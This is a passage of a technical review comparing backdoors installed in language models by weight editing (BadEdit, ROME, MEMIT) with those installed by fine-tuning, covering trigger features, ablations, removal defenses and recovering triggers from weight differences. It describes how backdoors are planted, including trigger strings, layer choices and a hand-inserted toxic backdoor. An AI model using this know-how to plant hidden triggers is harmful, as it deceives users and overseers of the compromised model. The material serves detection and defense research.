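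The starting ASR also affects detection. The sentiment detection prompts came from a different dataset than the film reviews used to install the backdoors. If the edited backdoor fired on fewer of these prompts, many triggered prompts would have looked clean because the model was processing them as clean.

The triggers and target labels need to match as well. The overview of the study's backdoors lists the same film-review dataset and measure of success for both sentiment attacks, but it doesn't give the trigger string or target label for either. A different trigger could explain a difference in detection, and a different target label could explain the induction gap, because a direction that favors "Negative" would not help produce the target label "Positive".

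Subtracting a feature's direction can also lower ASR without removing anything the backdoor uses, because it moves the residual stream by a fixed vector whether or not the feature was active. An edited backdoor has to outweigh the rest of the review, so a general disturbance could be enough to make it fail. Subtracting a random direction of the same length would show how much of the 42 is due to disturbance. Disturbance is a real concern here because the chance-level detection scores suggest that the trigger hardly changes the shared features in the edited model.

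Using an SAE may also bias the comparison toward fine-tuning. An SAE learns its dictionary from activations on ordinary text, but an edit's value may be a vector that no ordinary sentence would produce. The SAE might spread such a vector over many features or miss it. The mean-difference direction doesn't depend on a dictionary, and it induced the behavior twice as often as F3459 in the edited model but less often than F3459 in the LoRA model. This is consistent with the SAE representing the edit poorly, although 20% is still a weak effect.

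The placement of the SAEs matters for a similar reason. With an edit at layer 15, for example, the SAE at layer 9 could not detect its effect, and only the SAE at layer 18 would show the signal soon after it enters the residual stream. A LoRA backdoor that can change every layer has more chances to appear at one of the three SAEs.

A fairer experiment would also choose features from several edited backdoors and test them on fine-tuned ones. If those features worked well on edited backdoors and poorly on LoRA backdoors, the two methods would have partly separate mechanisms. If they worked equally well on both, the original result would mostly reflect the choice of source backdoors. This comparison covers one behavior, one editing method and one model, so it can't show whether the result holds for edits in general or only for this one.

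A fine-tuned backdoor can also rely on features other than the shared ones. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced an "inductive" backdoor in Qwen3-8B by pairing dates in 2027 with Israel-related content and dates in 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features didn't activate strongly, and they didn't reliably stop the behavior. Only two features controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Training a backdoor that biases the model toward one subject may simply strengthen the features for that subject.

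The strongest evidence that fine-tuned backdoors need the shared features comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who used Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning to remove the features' directions from the model's activations during poisoned fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the ASR of the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 8.57%, and that of a backdoor that produces a fixed biased response from 100% to zero. The ASR of one backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, barely changed, from 32.32% to 29.20%. Where the method worked, gradient descent did not find another way to implement the backdoor in the training time available. The experiment provides little evidence about edits, which involve no training of the weights. An equivalent test would prevent the optimizer from using the shared directions when it searches for the value, then check whether the edit still works.

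### Similar activation changes among fine-tuned backdoors

Iwahana and colleagues measured similarity without SAEs. For a trigger $t$ and a layer $\ell$, they define the trigger-activated change as

$$\mathrm{TAC}_{\ell}(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h_{\ell}(g(x,t)) - h_{\ell}(x)\right],$$

where $g(x,t)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger applied and $h_{\ell}$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. Subtracting the clean activation removes most of what is particular to the prompt. They averaged over 50 prompts and compared two triggers by the cosine similarity of their changes.

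They used three types of trigger: an inserted string, a writing style (the Bible's or Shakespeare's) and a sentence structure. Every backdoor in this comparison was meant to switch off the model's refusals, and the researchers trained each pair into the same model. In the lower layers, similarity varied with the type of trigger. From the middle layers onward, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The model apparently detects a string and a Shakespearean style in different ways, then represents their effect in much the same way.

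Two changes with a high cosine can still differ. Suppose each trigger's change consists of a part of length $s$ that both triggers share and a private part of length $p$, with all the parts perpendicular. The cosine is then $s^2/(s^2+p^2)$. A cosine of 0.8 allows private parts half as long as the shared one, and a cosine of 0.6 allows them to be 82% as long. The cosine also doesn't show whether the shared or the private part causes the behavior.

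Output similarity is a more serious problem. In the later layers, the state at the prompt's last token increasingly represents what the model is about to write, so two triggers that lead to the same kind of answer should produce similar activations there even if they work through unrelated mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two checks in a Llama model with two string triggers.

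The check used prompts on which the two triggers led to different answers. A separate model that measures similarity of meaning scored the pair of answers below 0.65 for only 4 of 99 prompts. On those four, the activation changes remained similar in the middle and later layers. In the example given, one trigger produced prose and the other code, but both answers were attempts to comply with the same request. The check therefore can't distinguish a shared backdoor mechanism from a shared representation of compliance.

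The second check compared the two triggers with a text suffix that produced similar outputs without any change to the weights. A search procedure had optimized the suffix to make the model comply. On 16 prompts, the suffix and both triggers led to answers with similarity of at least 0.85. The two triggers' activation changes were more similar to each other than to the suffix's, most clearly in the middle and later layers. This is better evidence that training gave the triggers something in common beyond the answers they produce. But both triggers were short strings trained into the model at the same time, and the suffix differed from them in form as well as in origin.

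None of these tests includes an edited backdoor. If one were added, high similarity in the last layers would be weak evidence of shared features if the edited and fine-tuned backdoors gave the same answer. The informative measurements would come from the layers just above the edit, where the inserted value has entered the residual stream but the model has not yet turned it into an answer.

### Removing one backdoor by removing another

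If two backdoors depend on the same mechanism, destroying one should damage the other. Iwahana and colleagues based a defense on this idea. They took a model with a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know, trained it to have a second backdoor with the known trigger "BadMagic", and then trained it to respond normally to "BadMagic". The table shows the unknown trigger's ASR in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the result of fine-tuning the model on refusals without any trigger.

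| Unknown trigger | Before the defense | After adding the known backdoor | After removing the known backdoor | Fine-tuning on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% | 57.58% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% | 87.88% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% | 24.24% |

Removing the known backdoor worked much better than training on refusals alone, so the effect isn't just a general increase in caution. The procedure also worked on backdoors with a harmless objective, giving wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The Llama model's accuracy was initially 2.0% with the unknown trigger and 1.5% with the known one. After the researchers removed the known backdoor, accuracy was 70.5% with either trigger and 72.0% with none.

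Some of the transfer may come from triggers that were never very specific. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already worked 33.33% of the time before the defender added anything, compared with 5.05% for prompts without a trigger. If the model was responding to odd strings in general, training it to ignore "BadMagic" would weaken that response too. But loose triggers can't explain all of the transfer. In a Mistral-7B-Instruct model backdoored to begin its answers with a fixed insult, the known trigger had no effect before the defender trained it in. Removing the known backdoor still cut the unknown one's ASR from 100% to 1.5%. Both backdoors produced the same phrase, so their outputs overlapped more in this case than in any other.

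The transfer was much weaker when the objectives differed. Iwahana and colleagues used a backdoor that switches off refusals as the unknown one and the fixed-insult backdoor as the known one. Removing the known backdoor lowered the unknown one's ASR from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and left it at about 83% in Mistral. The known backdoor's own ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models. The researchers conclude that backdoors with different objectives may share little of their internal mechanisms. Another possible explanation is that the removal examples give the model practice in refusing only when the objectives match. In that case they pair refusals with the same kind of request as the attack, whereas otherwise they are ordinary prompts with ordinary answers.

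This result is hard to reconcile with the features Mahmoud and colleagues found, which work across objectives as different as refusing ordinary requests and flipping a sentiment label. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models by further pre-training. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words. The behaviors were switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and continuing with "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which an ordinary continuation follows its trigger.

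In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer. The two fixed-phrase backdoors survived the removal of nearly every other backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behavior does. The transfer between the two language backdoors may come from overlap with components the model already uses, like the shared language heads in the Gaperon models, but this wouldn't obviously explain the transfer from the letter-case backdoors.

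They explain the pattern with a measure of how similarly two removals change the model. For each removal, they record how far the output of every attention head and MLP moves on triggered prompts. They then add up the differences between the two resulting profiles, and hypothesize that transfer occurs when the total is small. But the profiles contain only distances, not directions. If one removal moves a component's output by $(1,0)$ and the other moves it by $(0,1)$, the profiles match at that component even though the changes are perpendicular. Similar profiles can therefore show that two removals affect the same components, but not that they change the same feature.

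Among these removal experiments, only *Backdoor Collapse* includes an edited backdoor. Its defense fine-tunes two known backdoors into a suspect model, both with the neutral output "What can I say", and then trains the model to answer normally when their triggers appear. One test used a BadEdit model that assigned the wrong topic to news articles containing "tq". In the paper's example from Llama 2 7B, the edited model labeled a technology article "Sports". After the defender added the known backdoors, "tq" produced "What can I say", and after the recovery training the model labeled the article correctly. Across backdoors from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and editing, the final ASR was between 0 and 8.25%.

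The trigger "tq" came to produce the defender's phrase, though the defender never trained the model on that string. An edited trigger and two fine-tuned ones now produce the same output, which could mean that they share a feature. The researchers instead suggest that the strong training signal overwrites the unknown backdoor's answer. They also add a loss term that pulls the known triggers' final-layer states together. In their fine-tuned example, the states for the attacker's and the defender's triggers followed varied patterns in the middle layers and converged only in the last one, as they would if the model had merely learned to give the same answer to all of them. Loose triggers could also cause this, because a model trained to answer two odd strings with a neutral phrase may answer a third the same way. Testing "tq" on a clean model given the same two known backdoors would show how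 much of the overwriting depends on the edit.

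## Which layers and components each backdoor depends on

We can't tell which components a backdoor needs just from knowing which weights changed. BadEdit changes only three MLP matrices, but the backdoor may depend on much more of the model. Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight to install a behavior that depends on only a few components.

### Choosing where to edit

Li and colleagues moved their edit through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and measured the ASR on film reviews at each position. The ASR was close to 100% for layers 15 to 35 and notably lower for the first ten layers and the last five. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed wherever they edited. They chose their default layers, 15 to 17, by causal tracing, but these are at the edge of a wide range that works about equally well. They ran the sweep only on GPT-2 XL. They edited layers 6 and 7 in the 7-billion-parameter versions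 of Llama 2 and Falcon, and layers 10 and 11 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The model's architecture probably explains the weak results in the last five layers. No attention heads follow the last MLP, so a value written there at "tq" cannot move to the end of the prompt and affect the answer.

The weakness of the first ten layers is harder to explain, because a rare string should be easy to recognize there and keys in low layers tend to vary less with the surrounding text. One possible reason is that a value written early passes through many more layers before it reaches the answer, and those layers may alter or dilute it. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

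Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that the best layer for editing a fact need not be the layer where it appears to be stored. They compared causal tracing results with the success of edits at different layers, and tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. They also tested variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing results were related to success in one variant, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

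Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offer an explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They studied a form of activation patching that copies only one direction of an activation from one run to another. This can change the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, which plays no role when the model processes either input normally. They also showed a link between this kind of patching and rank-one edits.

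For example, suppose an MLP's output matrix discards the first dimension of its key and passes on the second, so $W = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. A triggered input produces the key $(1,0)$ and an untriggered one produces $(0,0)$. The layer returns zero for both, so it doesn't contribute to any response to the trigger. But copying the triggered key's component along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ into the untriggered run changes the key to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the output to $(0, 0.5)$, which neither input would normally produce. This happens because $v$ combines the first dimension, which differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is the same for both inputs.

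For a difference $\Delta k$ between the two keys, the patch changes the output by

$$Wv\,(v^{\top}\Delta k),$$

which is a rank-one update $u\,w^{\top}$ applied to $\Delta k$, with $u = Wv$ and $w = v$. A permanent edit can do the same thing with $w = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$. The layer then returns $(0,1)$ for the triggered key and still returns zero for the untriggered one.

An edit therefore needs a layer where the key identifies the trigger and the later layers will respond to the new value. The layer need not have used the trigger before. For a distinctive string like "tq", many layers should meet both conditions, as the sweep suggests. The editor largely chooses where to put the backdoor, so its location is weak evidence of where the model would have learned the same behavior.

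### What an edited backdoor needs from the rest of the model

An edited backdoor relies on unchanged layers to produce the trigger's key and to use the inserted value, but the attention heads it needs may depend on where the edit is made. An edit at layer 35 can use only the heads in later layers, while an edit at layer 15 can also use the heads between those two layers. Two edits with the same trigger and the same ASR could therefore depend on different heads.

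Testing this would require ablating heads in edited models. *Backdoor Collapse* tests a defense on a BadEdit model, but it ablates heads only in models backdoored by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the later layers. After editing models to answer "Negative", they changed the label word to "Bad" at test time. The ASR without solved examples in the prompt fell from 100% to 61.49% in GPT-2 XL and to 58.33% in GPT-J. When they replaced "Sports" with "Athlete" for news articles, the ASR was 95.90% in GPT-2 XL and 73.03% in GPT-J. They had optimized the inserted vector only for the original words, so it must affect the probability of more than one word. The later layers may be using the vector partly as a meaning rather than as a specific word, although it could also work by making the correct label less likely.

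### Early MLPs and embeddings in fine-tuned backdoors

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) studies which components a fine-tuned backdoor needs. Lamparth and Reuel trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters on sequences of words without grammar. A positive word was always followed by another positive word, and a negative word by another negative one. Some models also had a class of neutral words. They then fine-tuned the models on data in which 3% of the sequences switched from positive to negative after a particular positive word, such as "love".

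Negativity is the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words. After a positive word and the trigger, it was 0.35 in the model with two classes and 0.23 in the model with three. These backdoors are weak, but negativity was 0.01 after two ordinary positive words.

Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average over untriggered inputs reduced negativity to zero in both models. Doing the same to the second layer's attention output raised negativity to 0.44 and 0.63. Converting each component's output in the three-class model directly into word predictions showed that the second layer's attention heads favored positive words almost exclusively. Those heads seem to support the ordinary continuation, so removing them makes the backdoor stronger. Edited models show the same kind of competition between old and new paths.

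A component can be necessary for a backdoor without producing the hidden behavior. In the three-class model, the first and third MLPs pushed the prediction toward negative words at the trigger, but the second MLP's output favored only positive words. Removing the second MLP still eliminated the backdoor, perhaps because the third MLP depends on something the second one adds.

Different ways of replacing a component's output can lead to opposite conclusions about that component. In the three-class model, replacing the second layer's attention output with its average raised negativity from 0.23 to 0.63, but replacing it with the output from a run on two positive words reduced negativity to zero. Inserting activations from the positive run reduced negativity to 0.03 or less for every attention and MLP module. Lamparth and Reuel consider this test inconclusive because the inserted activations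 seem to disrupt such a small model too much.

They also froze parts of the models during the poisoned fine-tuning. With the MLPs frozen, the models learned only a weak backdoor that took 50% longer to train and had 60% lower negativity. The best backdoors came from leaving the MLPs free, especially when only the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and the first MLP could change. The researchers conclude that the backdoor requires the attention heads but that fine-tuning does not have to change them. A fine-tuned backdoor can therefore resemble an edited one, with changed MLP weights feeding a signal into unchanged attention heads.

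Lamparth and Reuel then tested GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on passages from books, 3% of which contained a three-word trigger followed by abusive language. Their ASR is the average probability a classifier assigns to a generated text being toxic, not a count of successes. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. The table shows the ASR with the trigger after they replaced one module's output with its average.

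| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged model) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The layer 1 ablations can't be interpreted, because removing either module made the model's text incoherent. In the other layers, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most, and ablating modules after layer 8 had no significant effect. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12, only slightly lower than replacing the layer 3 MLP alone. This dependence on early layers is consistent with how early the Gaperon models recognize triggers.

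Freezing localized the backdoor less clearly in GPT-2 Medium. With the layer 2 MLP frozen during fine-tuning, the ASR reached only 0.14. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 had just as large an effect (0.12 to 0.14), even though ablating modules at those depths had hardly mattered. The researchers suggest that freezing a module changes the course of training, so the model learns a different backdoor. The results may also reflect ordinary variation between training runs, since the researchers report only one value for each setting.

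### A backdoor inserted by hand

To check that they had found the right components, Lamparth and Reuel replaced whole MLPs with small linear modules. They collected an MLP's outputs over many inputs, found the main directions $a_i$ along which those outputs varied, and built the replacement

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i^{\top} h)\,a_i.$$

The replacement projects the module's input state $h$ onto each direction and scales the result by $\sigma_i$. Each term has rank one, like a ROME edit, but it uses the same direction for input and output, and the terms together replace the module instead of adding to it. The scaling factors are the only free parameters, and an automatic search chose them to reproduce the model's original negativity scores.

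In the two-class toy model, a rank-one replacement for the first MLP, the third, or both restored the negativity of 0.35 on triggered inputs. The search had aimed for this score, so the match alone is weak evidence, and changing the scale afterward is a better test. Multiplying the first module's factor by 0.6 reduced negativity to zero, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised it to 0.42, while untriggered inputs were unaffected. As a control, a rank-four module replaced the second layer's attention in the three-class model. Varying its scale had little effect, so a flexible replacement does not create a backdoor at every location.

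The researchers then used the same modules to add a backdoor to a GPT-2 Medium that had not been trained on poisoned data. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 raised the ASR from zero to 0.03. When they also mixed part of a swear word's embedding into the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, the ASR rose to 0.06, compared with 0.29 for the fine-tuned model.

This case falls between editing and fine-tuning. As with an edit, nobody trained the weights on poisoned examples, and the attacker chose which modules to change. But the attacker chose early MLPs and embeddings based on a study of a fine-tuned backdoor, and searched over scaling factors instead of using a formula. The ASR of 0.06 shows that changing these modules can move the output in the intended direction, but it is too low to show that they suffice for a backdoor as strong as the fine-tuned one. Lamparth and Reuel caution that their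 account of fine-tuned backdoors doesn't apply to backdoors made by editing MLP matrices with tools like ROME.

### Evidence for attention heads

Studies of larger models have emphasized attention heads more. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by some of the same researchers, Backdoor Attribution (2025). Backdoor Attribution scores each head by how much the probability of the attacker's output on triggered inputs falls, on average, when the head's output is set to zero. It then combines the highest-scoring heads' outputs into a single vector for steering the model toward the backdoor or away from it. Like other tests of necessity, scoring heads one at a time can miss heads that do the same job.

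*Backdoor Collapse* also tested heads individually, with the even-attention ablation described earlier. Its main example is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with the trigger "Current year 2024". In the critical layers, ablating a single head lowered the original trigger's ASR by 39.8% to 43.2%, depending on the head. For two triggers the researchers added later, the ranges were 38.2% to 60.2% and 38.8% to 51.4%.

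Every ablated head in a critical layer did similar damage, which suggests that the layer as a whole is sensitive to disturbance. If one head carried the trigger's signal, ablating it should have had a much larger effect than ablating its neighbors. The results were similar for a second model, in which RLHF had installed the backdoor. Ablating one head in layer 5 or layer 11 reduced the ASR by 97.0% on average over all the heads in the layer, whereas the same ablation in layers 4, 6 and 7 reduced it by 18.9% to 28.4%. The experiment shows that the layer matters, but it doesn't identify particular heads. The researchers also don't report how the ablations affected the model's ordinary answers, so they can't rule out that the critical layers are simply where this kind of disturbance does the most harm to the model in general.

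The critical layers for a given trigger can change with later training. After the researchers trained further backdoors into the Qwen model, the critical layer for the original trigger moved from 18 to 4. In the RLHF model, the critical layers moved from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7. By then the original triggers produced the defender's phrase instead of the attacker's output, so the measurements before and after may concern different behaviors.

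SafeSeek searches for groups of components instead of testing them one at a time. Yu and colleagues installed backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by LoRA, using 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They then gave every unit a mask of 0 (off) or 1 (on) and optimized the masks by gradient descent without changing the weights. The search favors a small set of units whose removal makes triggered inputs produce normal answers and leaves normal behavior intact. The units can be attention heads or "neurons", which here means single outputs of any weight matrix, including those inside attention. Neuron-level results therefore aren't specific to MLPs.

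The table shows the results for a backdoor that makes the Llama model refuse harmless requests when the prompt begins with a trigger phrase. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Units removed | Share removed | ASR, same kind of data | ASR, other data | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Neurons | 0.42% of neurons | 0.0% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| Heads | 3.61% of heads | 6.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
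| Heads and neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 65.1% |

The model has 1,024 heads, so 3.61% is 37 heads. Removing them disabled most of the backdoor without lowering the score on GSM8K, the mathematics test. This test is an important control because a model that has stopped working altogether can also have an ASR of zero. This happened when the researchers left out a step that keeps the masks strictly on or off during the search, and the GSM8K score was zero too.

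Subtler triggers were somewhat harder to disable. One backdoor used a poetic style as its trigger and made the model misclassify news articles. Removing 0.14% of the Llama model's neurons lowered the ASR from 100% to 15.2%, or to 30.1% on news from a different source. In the Qwen model, removing 0.08% lowered it to 10.9% and 6.6%, respectively.

Yu and colleagues also looked for a set of units that can produce the backdoor with every other unit off. For the refusal backdoor in the Llama model, this set contained about 1.7% of the units and produced the backdoor response 100% of the time with the trigger, but almost never without it. The reported figures suggest that these units are not separate from those that support normal abilities, although the researchers describe them as separate. The cleaned model, which no longer has the backdoor, keeps 99.58% of all units, and its overlap with this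 set is also 1.70% of all units. Almost the whole set is therefore still present in the cleaned model, and any randomly chosen 1.7% of units would overlap with that model about as much.

The units whose removal disables the backdoor are mostly different from the units that suffice to produce it. One explanation is that the sufficient units produce the backdoor only when the rest of the model is off and cannot promote the normal answer. Another is that the search for sufficient units creates some of the behavior, since choosing which units to keep is a form of training. Running the same search on a model that was never poisoned would show how much of the behavior the search can create.

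### How the MLP and head findings fit together

The findings for MLPs and for heads are compatible if an MLP turns the trigger into a signal and heads then carry that signal to the end of the prompt. Removing either stage would then disable the backdoor, so an experiment that tests only one type of component would find that the backdoor depends on that type.

A component can appear less important when several others carry the same signal. Suppose an MLP writes a signal of strength 1 at the trigger and four heads each carry a quarter of it to the end of the prompt. The backdoor succeeds if the total that arrives exceeds the evidence for the correct answer. If that evidence is 0.6, removing the MLP leaves no signal, so the backdoor fails. Removing one head leaves 0.75 and the backdoor still succeeds, so each head appears unnecessary, but removing any two leaves 0.5 and it fails. If the evidence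 varies evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, removing one head lowers the ASR from 100% to 75%.

Redundancy of this kind could explain why replacing a whole attention layer in GPT-2 Medium had little effect while removing 37 heads from the Llama model disabled its backdoor. It fits the results in *Backdoor Collapse* less well, because ablating a single head that carries a small share of the signal should not cut the ASR by 40%. This is another reason to suspect that the paper's ablations disturb the layer as a whole.

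The position of the trigger also affects how important attention appears to be. Lamparth and Reuel tested their toy models on two-word inputs that ended in the trigger, so, as in the Gaperon experiments, no attention head had to carry the signal to a later position. Such tests will understate the role of attention. In GPT-2 Medium the trigger came earlier in the text, but they ablated attention only one layer at a time, and several layers may have carried the same information.

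Model size is a weaker explanation. GPT-2 Medium is about 20 times smaller than the models in the head studies, but those studies also used chat-trained models, different triggers and different hidden behaviors, and their backdoors were far more reliable. No experiment in this group varies size alone. Results in *Backdoor Collapse* suggest that size can't be the full explanation, because the original trigger's critical layer in the Qwen model was 18, while the triggers added later to the same model depended mainly on layer 4. The added triggers differed from the original in wording, hidden behavior and training data, any of which could account for the difference in layers.

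Which weights are trained may also matter. Lamparth and Reuel predict, but did not test, that LoRA restricted to attention matrices should install weaker backdoors than ordinary fine-tuning because the MLPs could not change. The LoRA backdoors in *SafeSeek* reached an ASR of 85.6% to 100%, but Yu and colleagues specify only the adapters' rank, not which matrices they modified, so these results don't show whether the prediction is right.

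### Training and editing at the same place

Training can work well in layers where editing works poorly. Li and colleagues' LWP baseline trained only the first five layers of GPT-2 XL and, with the full poisoned dataset, reached an ASR of 99.76% on film reviews and 99.77% on news articles. Edits to the first ten layers of the same model were notably less effective on film reviews. In GPT-J, training only the first three layers gave ASRs of 99.11% on film reviews and 98.72% on news articles.

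The early layers can therefore support a strong backdoor, even though it is hard to write one there by editing. But LWP had the advantage of being able to change attention heads and both MLP matrices, coordinate changes across five layers, and learn from the full set of reviews. With only 15 examples, LWP reached 91.21%, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 50.92%, near chance. The clean examples in that small set were all positive reviews, so the model may have learned to answer "Positive" whenever "tq" was absent. With solved examples in the prompt, the trigger stopped working entirely.

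The comparison changes the method, the amount of data, and the number and type of trainable weights at once. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune a rank-one adapter on the output matrix of a single MLP and compare it with a ROME-style edit to the same matrix, using the same trigger and examples. Both changes would have the form $u\,w^{\top}$, so only the way of finding the two vectors would differ. Repeating the experiment at every layer would show whether the trained adapter also fails in the first ten layers. If it succeeded there, the weakness would come from the editing procedure, and if it failed, a single rank-one change would not be enough at that depth, regardless of the method used to find it.

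Ablating each head above the changed layer in the same pair of models would also test directly whether the trained value and the calculated one reach the answer through the same heads. Because all other weights are identical and frozen, any difference would have to come from the vectors $u$ and $w$.

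## What can be read from the changed weights

Attackers often start from a public model, so an inspector may be able to download the original and subtract its weights from those of the backdoored model. The difference, $\Delta W = W' - W$, is zero in every matrix that the attacker left unchanged. After an edit, an inspector can therefore see which matrices changed, and $\Delta W$ also contains much of the information needed to find the trigger.

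### Counting edits and naming their subjects

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, worked out how much an inspector can recover when the edits concern facts. With a standard identity from linear algebra, they rewrote MEMIT's update for a batch of $N$ edits as

$$\Delta W = R\,\left(I + K^{\top}C^{-1}K\right)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

The $N$ columns of $K$ are the keys, the $N$ columns of $R$ are the gaps between wanted and current values, and $C$ summarizes the ordinary keys, as before. The middle factor is $N$ by $N$, so the rank of the product cannot exceed $N$. It equals $N$ as long as no key is a linear combination of the others and no gap is a linear combination of the others. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred edits, this should almost always hold unless two edits share both subject and prompt.

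The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows this rank. It splits any matrix into rank-one components ordered by their sizes, which are called singular values. An inspector can count the edits by counting the singular values of $\Delta W$ that are clearly larger than rounding error.

The same formula leads to the subjects. Each row of $\Delta W$ is a mixture of the keys, distorted by $C^{-1}$. Multiplying by $C$ removes the distortion:

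$$\Delta W\,C = R\,\left(I + K^{\top}C^{-1}K\right)^{-1}K^{\top}.$$

The inspector doesn't know $R$, but $R$ affects only the proportions in which the keys are mixed, so the rows of $\Delta W\,C$ span the same space as the keys.

The toy layer shows why the multiplication matters. Its trigger key was $(1,1)$, and the edit changed the weights by the rows $(-0.2,-0.8)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$. Their direction has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the trigger's key but 0.97 with the rare key $(0,1)$, so an inspector who compared them directly would name the wrong word. Multiplying by $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ turns the rows into $(-0.8,-0.8)$ and $(0.8,0.8)$. The cosine similarity is then 1 with the trigger's key and 0.71 with each of the ordinary keys.

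In a real model, Sun and colleagues take the $N$ main row directions of $\Delta W\,C$ and a list of candidate subjects. They put each candidate into a generic sentence ("The mother tongue of ... is"), run the original model, and record the key at the candidate's last token. The candidate's score is the share of that key's length that lies in the space spanned by the $N$ directions. One sentence per candidate is enough because the key depends mostly on the subject. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than half of the attention went to the subject's tokens regardless of the sentence, and the keys for one subject were very similar across ten sentences.

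The table shows the share of subjects recovered from 2,000 candidates after 100 simultaneous CounterFact edits. The comparison method ranks candidates by how much the model's predictions changed, without looking at the weights. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that confines the edit to directions in which ordinary keys have very small components.

| Model | MEMIT, from weights | MEMIT, from outputs | AlphaEdit, from weights | AlphaEdit, from outputs |
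|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95% | 88% | 96% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 68% | 99% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 59% | 95% | 51% |

The method identified the subject of a single ROME edit every time. Recall on MEMIT edits fell by at most 3 percentage points when the researchers lengthened the candidate list to 10 million names, and it stayed at 94% or higher after ten successive rounds of 100 edits. The method still worked when they estimated $C$ from only 100 text samples.

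One method uses the model's confidence to find which fact about a subject was edited. An edited model is unusually confident in its new answer, so the method inserts the subject into 1,000 candidate prompts and picks the one where the model's uncertainty about the next word has dropped most. For 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the true prompt ranked first about half the time and was in the top 20 for 94% to 99% of subjects. When the facts were phrased as questions, it was in the top 20 for 55% to 83%.

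### From subjects to triggers

Sun and colleagues tested their method only on facts, although they suggest that auditors could use it to check that a released edit doesn't inject a backdoor. The same algebra applies to a ROME-style backdoor with one key, with the trigger in the subject's place. Using several keys and layers doesn't alone rule out the method, since MEMIT uses both. Sun and colleagues analyze only the lowest edited layer, because its keys come from unchanged parts of the model.

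BadEdit's update is the sum of two terms, one for triggered keys and one for clean keys, and the rewriting works on each term separately. After multiplication by $C$, the rows of the sum mix both sets of keys. In the lowest edited layer, this should remain true across BadEdit's successive batches, because changing a layer's output matrix doesn't alter the keys that enter it. The keys of "tq" and those from 15 ordinary reviews should therefore lie in the recovered space. This follows from the formula, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

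The rank of the weight change would be a poor guide to the number of backdoors. One BadEdit backdoor can leave a change of rank 30, while a MEGen edit built from 30 examples should leave a change of rank close to 1. The MEGen edit is easier to inspect, because a single row direction would point to the trigger and the word before it.

Finding the candidates is the harder part, because a trigger can be any string, whereas a fact has a named subject. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an inspector could score each of them, and Sun and colleagues' method kept working on lists 200 times as long. But there are more than 100 trillion possible sequences of three tokens, and a topic or writing style has no last token at which to take a key. For a concept trigger, the inspector would have to compare the recovered direction with a list of concept directions instead.

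An unstable key could also be a problem. Li and colleagues based BadEdit on the observation that a trigger's representation varies with its context, while the method of Sun and colleagues depends on the representation staying much the same. The two claims concern different strings and models, however. BadEdit's use of many contexts may even help the inspector, because the recovered space then covers more of the variation and is more likely to contain a key from a new sentence.

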